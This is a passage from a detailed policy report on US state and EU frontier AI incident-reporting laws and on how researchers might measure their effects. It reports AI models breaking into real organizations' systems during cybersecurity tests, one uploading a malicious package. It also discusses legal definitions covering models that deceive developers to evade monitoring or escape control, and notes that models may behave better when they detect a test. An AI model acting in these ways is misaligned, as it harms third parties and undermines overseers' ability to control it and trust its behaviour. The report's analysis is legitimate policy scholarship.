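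Newer estimators, which *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) surveys, avoid the problem by comparing adopting states only with states that have no law yet. In the example, that leaves one valid comparison, between the 2024 and 2025 adopters in 2024:

(9 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −1.

This is the correct first-year effect. The price is that nothing can be estimated for 2025, when no state without a law remains.

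The flaw is not always serious. In one set of state data that the survey discusses, forbidden comparisons carried a weight of only 0.06, and researchers can calculate this weight for their own data with standard software. Gueorguieva and colleagues do not report this weight, and the alternative versions they describe are all two-way fixed effects regressions. Since 24 states on their list had no law through 2025, a newer estimator would have plenty of valid comparisons.

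### A better test in the 2026 elections

The study's lasting contribution is its way of measuring the outcome. Because campaigns publish their material, researchers could run the same detectors on it in every state, including those without laws, and on archived material from before the laws existed. Studies of driverless cars seldom have mileage from states that don't require companies to report it, and nobody outside the vendors has hiring scores from before New York's Local Law 144. Detectors could still miss more AI use after a law passes if campaigns respond by disguising it, but campaigns can't keep a public post out of the count.

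The November 2026 elections allow a much stronger comparison. Six states on Gueorguieva and colleagues' list passed their laws in 2025, and Public Citizen lists five more in the first half of 2026: Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont. All eleven states elected House members in both 2024 and 2026, so researchers would no longer depend on special elections. About 19 states still had no law and could serve as the comparison group.

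Researchers would need to check that each law was in force. In September 2026, a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). Researchers would also need to collect campaign material soon. Gueorguieva and colleagues had to drop about 45% of candidates from their comparison because they could not find usable campaign content for them.

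## The first year of frontier AI reporting laws

Companies that train the most powerful AI models also have reporting duties, but the most sensitive information they report goes only to the government, unlike the AI labels that campaigns must show to every voter who sees an ad. California's SB 53, the first such state law in the United States, took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has had similar duties since August 2025.

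During security tests in 2026, AI models from three companies broke into the computer systems of real organizations. California's law probably did not require the companies to report these break-ins, mainly because nobody was hurt.

### Who must report, and what

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training one. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

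*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives every frontier developer two main duties. The developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses, and it must tell the state about critical safety incidents.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their reports on new models must summarize the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

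New York's law, the RAISE Act, copies most of California's. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences as minor but meaningful. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, *Section 1421*, 2026). New York also created an oversight office and requires large frontier developers to register with it.

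Illinois requires registration too. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

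The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply. Most large Western developers have signed it, but Meta refused.

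| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Training operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 (presumed) |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
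| Incident reports open to the public | No | No | No | No |
| First official summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | No fixed date |

The state deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, and Illinois's 72 hours run from the moment it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. If engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on March 4 and confirm it on March 12, the Illinois report would be due by March 7, but the developer could argue that it had until March 27 in California. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists both starting points, joined by "or", so a developer there might claim that it had until March 15. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority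 within 24 hours.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. Under the EU's rules, a company with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Only a state's attorney general can sue for its penalties, and Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows that New York's apply only to large frontier developers. The same is true in California and Illinois. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents in all three states, but none of the laws sets a fine if it fails to do so.

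### Four kinds of incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It can be any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
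- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

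Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a model caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack but injured nobody, its developer would probably not have to report the attack unless the model had also deceived the developer.

New York's legislators first considered a much wider definition of an incident. A 2025 version of the bill on the New York State Senate's website included a model acting without a user's request, the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, and unauthorized use of a model. These counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they provided "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill also set maximum fines at ten times the present level and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

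Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that California's bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, similarly found that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A law that mostly requires what companies already do is unlikely to change their behavior much.

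### Claude in other people's systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models behaved badly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

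None of the four categories in California's law clearly fits. Nobody stole or altered Claude's weights. The models arguably escaped their developer's control, but Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. The break-ins resemble the unsupervised cyberattacks in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, has an exception for tests designed to bring it out, which might not have applied because these tests measured hacking ability. But by Anthropic's account, the models did not deceive the company.

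| Law | Would it have required a report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No injury, and no deception of the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, if already in force | Probably not | Same definition |
| Illinois's SB 315, if already in force | Probably not | Same definition |
| New York's 2025 bill | Probably | Covered control failures and unrequested actions, with no injury needed |
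| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly | Serious harm to property counts, and the code has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |

Under New York's 2025 bill, the duty to report the incidents depends on whether they were evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. If a model hacks real organizations while ignoring signs that they are real, that seems to be such evidence, but a company could argue that the test setup was at fault. Under EU rules, the duty depends on how much damage the break-ins did and whether the model was on the European market.

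In each case the developer makes the first judgment. Anthropic investigated its own models and found no concealment. If it had found any, it would also have had to decide whether the concealment "materially" increased catastrophic risk. New York City employers have similar discretion in deciding whether a hiring tool falls under the city's law, and most of those that replied to researchers said theirs did not.

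California's emergency agency, Cal OES, also accepts reports from the public through the portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so an organization whose systems Claude had entered could have filed one. However, the agency has to review reports from developers but not those from the public.

Anthropic published its account anyway. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. These disclosures went beyond what California's law seems to require, but they don't show that voluntary disclosure is enough. A company whose model breaks into somebody else's system has reason to expect the victim to notice, and Mythos 5 left its package in a public place. Companies have less reason to disclose a failure that stays on their own computers.

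For researchers, the gap between the law and these events matters more than any fine. Cal OES's official count of critical safety incidents for 2026 could be zero, even though three leading developers acknowledged break-ins by their models that year.

### Models below the threshold

Claude's break-ins might have fallen outside the state laws even if somebody had been hurt. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

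Legislators used training compute as a rough measure of how dangerous a model could be. The measure becomes less accurate as companies learn to train better models with less compute. If training efficiency doubled every year, a company could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the state laws would not cover the newer model.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" leaves room for some Claude models above it. But most of the duties apply model by model. For a company that has at least one frontier model, these are the duties concerning its smaller ones:

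| Duty | Does it apply to a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing the model | No |
| Cover the model in the published framework | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, but California and Illinois encourage it |
| Summarize the risks of using the model internally | No |
| Make no false statements about following the framework | Yes, if the company claims to have applied the framework to the model |
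| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Yes in California; in Illinois, only for risks from frontier models |

California's whistleblower protections cover more AI models than the rest of its law because the state's labor code defines catastrophic risk separately. That definition includes risks from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. An Anthropic employee responsible for assessing such risks could therefore be legally protected when warning the attorney general about a smaller Claude model, even though Anthropic would have no duty to report the same danger. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

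A company that has never trained or started to train a model above the threshold isn't a frontier developer, so even the employee protections don't apply to it.

The count of operations includes later training. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the initial training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total, 9 × 10^25, is under the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The updated model is a frontier model, so the developer must report on it, though it did not have to report on the almost identical earlier version.

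The final laws don't mention distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's 2025 bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. Under the final laws, a company could train a frontier model for its own use and release a smaller distilled version, which might not count as one. The public would then see no report about the model people were using, and the company would send its assessments of the larger model to the state in confidence.

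California's legislators expected the definition to become outdated. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation, but they did not mention that a leading company's best models might fall below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover. Kaplan's remark about mistaken estimates suggests that outsiders often can't at present.

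The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, compared with 10^26 in the state laws, so it should cover many models that the state laws don't. A developer could therefore have to report to the AI Office about a model that California's law doesn't cover.

### Frameworks and an early complaint

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, according to the statute's findings, though not all of them reported consistently. The law lets a company put the required information about a new model in a system card, which many companies were already publishing. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

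A company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. In February 2026, according to Fortune, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

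No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. That doesn't show that the attorney general found the complaint baseless, because the law doesn't require any announcement about investigations. It also doesn't show that companies complied.

The dispute shows how the law could make frameworks less useful. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but sets no minimum for what it must promise. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "we will consider appropriate safeguards," which promises almost nothing, to "we will not release a model rated high without safeguard X," which an outsider can check and a court can enforce. The theory predicts that firms will define their duties narrowly, which here would mean wording a policy vaguely rather than defining a crash narrowly.

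In December 2025, around the time SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy it had maintained voluntarily since 2023. Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy. TIME reported that the company had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. In the new version, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk.

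Anthropic was set to publish more information in 2026 while making a weaker commitment than in 2025. SB 53 may have encouraged the additional disclosure, but the company gave other reasons for weakening its commitment, including competition from developers that had made no such pledge. Comparing one company's documents from before and after a law can't separate the law's effect from that of competition.

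Frameworks are a promising subject for a study because anyone can compare a 2025 version with its 2026 replacement. Driverless car researchers lack this kind of comparison for stalled cars in California because they have no figures from before the state required them. A researcher could count the commitments in each framework that an outsider could check, such as a named test or a fixed threshold, and see whether the number rose or fell. SB 53 helps by requiring a developer to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

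Such a count would show what companies promise but not whether their reports are accurate. METR, an independent evaluator, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated how much its AI research was speeding up. METR could make that judgment because Anthropic had given it access to internal data. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues more broadly that companies' own reports consistently underestimate threats, and ranks more independent evaluators among the state's top priorities. Illinois's audits could provide an independent check from 2028. They will cover whether a developer follows its own framework, has sound internal controls and publishes what the law requires, but auditors won't be required to judge whether the models are safe.

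### Reports that the public can't read

The states keep incident reports confidential even after an investigation ends. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' warnings and summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. California legislators justified this by saying that releasing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

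In Ding's model of two competing laboratories, a public warning can reveal technical progress and lead a rival to speed up, which is another argument for secrecy. But secrecy also prevents customers, investors and journalists from applying the kind of pressure they seem to have put on gas drillers and mine owners. If confidential reports make frontier AI safer, it will be because regulators act on them or because developers learn something by writing them.

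The reports may not contain enough to act on. California asks for the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't ask what caused the incident or what the developer changed afterwards. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets New York's office consider requiring more information, including details after an incident.

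New York is still building the office that will read AI developers' reports. The state announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on November 10, and a week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Kolt and colleagues had warned that agencies might lack the capacity to use such reports.

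*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports to other states. New York's law already lets its office share reports with other government bodies and keeps the shared copies exempt from disclosure.

The public will get at most summaries of critical safety incidents. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because few developers are covered, the agency may have to leave out almost everything that could identify one.

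Even a count of incidents would be hard to interpret. A zero could mean that no incident happened, that developers judged their incidents to fall outside the definition, that the models involved were below the threshold, or that a developer broke the law by not reporting. The summary also doesn't have to include any measure of exposure, such as how many frontier models companies were running or for how many hours. Three incidents in ten thousand hours of unsupervised work by AI agents would be a much higher rate than three in ten million.

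The count could also fall for an administrative reason. All three states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York still requires those developers to send it a copy of each report. California's law has no such requirement, so if Cal OES accepted a federal rule, incidents could disappear from its yearly summary without becoming less common.

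New York's registration list may be more informative at first than any incident summary. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company. New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires the office to publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed, which will be the first official public record of which companies consider themselves covered. If a well-known developer is missing from the list, it could have no model above the threshold in New York, or it could have failed to comply. A company that fails to register owes $1,000 for each day.

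California may change its rules before anyone has measured their effect. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether to require independent verification, place auditors inside companies and expand incident reporting, according to Moses. A wider definition of an incident would probably increase the number of reports in 2027 or 2028, even if models became safer.

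### Whether anyone moved or held back a model

There is no public case of a developer moving its training or testing out of California because of SB 53. Moving would achieve little, because the law's reporting duties depend on which models a company has trained, not where it trained them. A developer that moved its training to a data center in Texas would still have to report. By contrast, Uber could avoid California's driverless car rules by trucking 16 cars out of the state.

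New York's registration duty does depend on place, since it applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. A developer could avoid it only by giving up its New York customers. Staying would cost little by comparison. Registered companies share the cost of running the oversight office. If five of them split a $5 million annual budget equally, each would pay $1 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

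A more realistic response is to withhold a model from one jurisdiction, as Meta did in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal (image and text) Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. But its main dispute was over whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts, and the EU's incident-reporting duties for such models did not begin until a year later.

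In 2026, OpenAI held back a model everywhere, including in places without reporting laws. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in September. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. SB 53 may have given OpenAI an extra reason for caution, because it could be fined for releasing a model in breach of its own framework. But the largest fine is $1 million, and OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards.

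A developer could also respond by releasing fewer models and using more of them internally. Public reports on new models are due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A model used only for the company's own research therefore appears in no public report, however capable it is. The reports probably cost too little to make developers keep models in-house, but researchers who count only published reports would miss such a change.

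## Whether state differences can guide frontier AI rules

California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027, and Congress may decide soon afterwards whether states can keep regulating frontier AI. People who want the states to go first expect state laws to supply evidence for a national rule. Supporters of preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, want one national rule now. Some critics doubt that any disclosure law will change what companies do unless somebody checks the disclosures.

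### The case for letting states go first

Legislators have to write rules for frontier AI before they know how dangerous it is. Acting early may impose useless precautions, but waiting for proof may allow the harm to come first. An international group of 96 experts called this the "evidence dilemma". In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends rules that produce evidence. Governor Newsom commissioned the report when he vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill in 2024.

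They recommend public information from developers, legal protection for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm. They argue that incident reports can reveal dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate, and that the reports cost companies little because companies file them only when something goes wrong. States can try such rules first, if they keep them similar enough to limit paperwork.

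California passed SB 53 three months later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as an experiment that can inform federal policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. So far SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, since it doesn't require outside audits. The report itself says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

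States have also tried policies that Congress has not. According to CSIS, California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it from their final texts, while Illinois kept its audit requirement. The June 2026 House draft combined the common elements of the state laws with independent verification organizations, which Virginia and Connecticut had recently written into law.

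Within a year or two, Congress can learn from state reporting laws whether companies file what the law asks for, how many staff an agency needs to read the filings, and which definitions cause disputes. But comparing states is a poor way to find out whether a rule makes models safer.

### The case for one national rule

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued for a national rule in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, so protection shouldn't depend on a person's zip code. If a model built in California injured people in Ohio, the developer would report to California, and Ohio's officials might never see the report. The White House went further in March 2026, saying that states should not regulate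 AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Supporters also say that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow. This argument is less convincing for frontier AI than for AI in general. The three frontier laws use nearly the same definitions, so a developer can probably satisfy all three with one framework and a few extra forms.

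No attempt to override state AI laws has yet become a statute. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped it (CSIS). That November, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Members of Congress soon wrote a letter objecting to putting another ban in the annual defense bill (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025).

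On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no such power. By then Colorado had already replaced its act, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may change state laws even when Congress passes nothing.

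Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft federal bill Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports nationally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

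In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes that version more likely to pass there. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not published the text by mid-September.

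If Congress barred stricter state laws, researchers would lose less evidence than the idea of states as laboratories suggests, because three similar laws that cover the same companies leave little to compare. The bigger loss would be that states could no longer try stricter laws.

### Disclosure that nobody checks

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act rely heavily on companies' own accounts. A company that writes its own safety policy, judges its own incidents and summarizes its own tests could meet every reporting duty without making its models safer. Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call transparency "often insufficient" without verification and cite scholars who warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They also point to tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which did not fully share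 what they knew about climate change.

AI developers' voluntary disclosures have not impressed outside reviewers. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. The group SaferAI gave the best company it rated 34% for the maturity of its risk management. The raters chose their own criteria, and a company may test more than it publishes. But New York's hiring audits raise the same concern, because the state's auditor found possible breaches in them that the city had missed.

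A disclosure law also leaves the final decision about releasing a model with the company. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that choice. If a rival had released a similar model, a disclosure law would have required the rival only to publish a report.

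In the older studies, drillers and mine owners improved after disclosure laws, but monitoring stations and federal inspectors were independently measuring the pollution and violations. The studies therefore support disclosure backed by outside measurement. Frontier AI mostly lacks such measurement, so this evidence doesn't refute the critics.

### Why comparing states doesn't work here

A difference-in-differences study needs a group that the rule doesn't affect. Suppose SB 53 leads a developer to add three safety tests before each release. The company sells the same model in Texas, so the model Texans use also goes through three more tests. Subtracting Texas's change from California's gives 3 − 3 = 0, although the law caused all three tests. Waymo's nationwide freeway pause created the same problem for driverless cars, although each car was still on a particular state's roads. Bommasani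 and colleagues make a similar point about regulation in general, that governments can confine rules on pesticides, building codes and seat belts to a territory, but computing technology crosses borders.

Researchers also lack a clean baseline from before the laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and some had already done so. CSIS describes the laws and the companies' practices as evolving together, with advice from the same few companies and experts. Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and was vice chair of a group drafting Europe's code of practice. So if companies do what the laws require, that might only be because the laws were written to match what they already did.

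The most serious incidents are also rare. Suppose frontier developers have an average of 4 a year, and a reporting rule cuts this to 3. A quarter fewer catastrophes or near-catastrophes would be a large success, but a standard test would need about 55 years of data before the rule and 55 after to detect the drop.

The calculation uses square roots, because the square root of a random count has a standard deviation of about ½ however large the count is. Over *T* years, the expected counts are 4*T* and 3*T*, and their square roots differ by

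√(4*T*) − √(3*T*) = 0.268 √*T*.

The standard deviation of that difference is √(¼ + ¼) = 0.707. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a test at the 5% level, the difference must be 2.80 standard deviations, so

*T* = (2.80 × 0.707 / 0.268)² ≈ 55.

A study that included a comparison group with its own 4 incidents a year would take 109 years, roughly twice as long as one without it, because the group's count also varies by chance. A study is feasible only if the effect is very large or the events are much more common.

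| Incidents per year before the rule | After the rule | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 55 |
| 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.5 |

Companies would have replaced their models several times in those four years. The last row is more promising. If developers recorded minor failures, such as an AI agent exceeding its permissions without doing damage, researchers could detect a 25% drop in these failures within about a year. They would still have to show that the minor failures have the same causes as the serious ones.

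### Comparing documents, models and deadlines

Researchers don't have to wait for incidents. They can compare how the number of checkable commitments in safety frameworks changed at developers that the laws cover and at developers that they don't. Suppose covered developers go from an average of 10 such commitments to 12, and the others from 6 to 7. The estimated effect is

(12 − 10) − (7 − 6) = +1.

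The study would need saved copies of every version, a fixed definition of a checkable commitment, and readers who don't know which company or year a document comes from.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives researchers an outside baseline, because it scored 14 developers before any state law took effect. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% about how they reduce those risks and 15% about the effects of their models on society. Rescoring the same companies on the same questions could show whether openness about risks improved faster at covered developers. The score for effects on society would provide a check, because SB 53 requires little disclosure about how people use a model after its release. If that score rose as much as the score for risks, the law probably did not cause the improvement.

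Finding enough developers for the comparison is harder. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, made by OpenAI and xAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Companies may know of others, since outsiders can only estimate training compute. The European Union's rules probably cover many of the developers that the state laws don't, so the study would measure only what the state laws add to those rules.

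With so few companies, a researcher could use a permutation test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference between covered and uncovered developers at least as large as the one observed. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. If all three covered developers improved more than all three others, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20, or 5%, which is the strongest result possible with six companies. With five covered and five uncovered developers, the strongest possible result would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%.

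Comparing models from the same company would remove the effect of differences between companies. Under the state laws, a developer must publish a report on a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not on a smaller one. If the developer describes the risks of its larger models more fully than those of equally capable smaller ones, the law may be the reason. The study would need verified compute figures, and it should check whether models cluster just below 10^26 operations, which would suggest that companies are avoiding the duty to report.

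The laws' different starting dates are of limited use because the companies that come under New York's law in January 2027 will already have been under California's for a year. But the deadlines for reporting an incident also differ: California allows 15 days, and New York will usually allow 72 hours. If reports reach California an average of 12 days after discovery in 2026 and 3 days after it in 2027, New York's shorter deadline is the likely cause, because a company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to delay California's copy. This comparison requires enough incidents to average, along with their discovery and filing dates, which the public won't see. Faster reports also matter for safety only if companies fix the faults sooner.

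### Testing the same models from outside

Outside testers can make up for the shortage of incidents by producing failures on purpose. Suppose a model obeys a dangerous request in 4% of attempts and its successor does so in 3%. With about 5,300 attempts on each model, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and software can run that many attempts in far less than 55 years.

But the improvement might have nothing to do with a reporting rule, since developers make models safer for many reasons. Outside tests are better for checking whether companies' own reports became more accurate. Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 1% before the law and testers find 4%. After the law, it reports 2.5% for its next model and testers find 3%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to half a point. If the gap shrinks more at covered developers than at others, the law probably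 made their reports more accurate.

The federal government has part of what this requires. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests in its comments on a proposed federal framework that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

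Testers would also need access to older models, which companies retire, and the freedom to publish bad results. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked in 2024 for legal protection for those who do it. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they may behave better when tested. Testers can reduce this problem by building tests from records of real tasks, but they would have to get those records from the developers.

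### Estimating how many incidents go unreported

A count of reports is hard to interpret without knowing what share of incidents get reported. Researchers can estimate how many are missing by comparing two lists of incidents, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year. Journalists, users and security researchers find 10, and 6 incidents are on both lists. Developers reported 6 of the 10 that outsiders found, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all incidents, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about 4 are on neither list.

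This assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that developers are as likely to report an incident that outsiders found as one that outsiders missed. That is probably false for AI, because outsiders rarely learn about failures on a company's internal systems. Suppose there were 45 incidents, 15 on other people's systems and 30 inside the companies. Developers report 9 of the 15 and 3 of the 30. Outsiders find 10 of the 15, including 6 that developers reported, and none of the 30. The counts would be the same as before, with 12 incidents reported by developers, 10 found by outsiders and 6 on both lists, but the true capture rate would be 27%.

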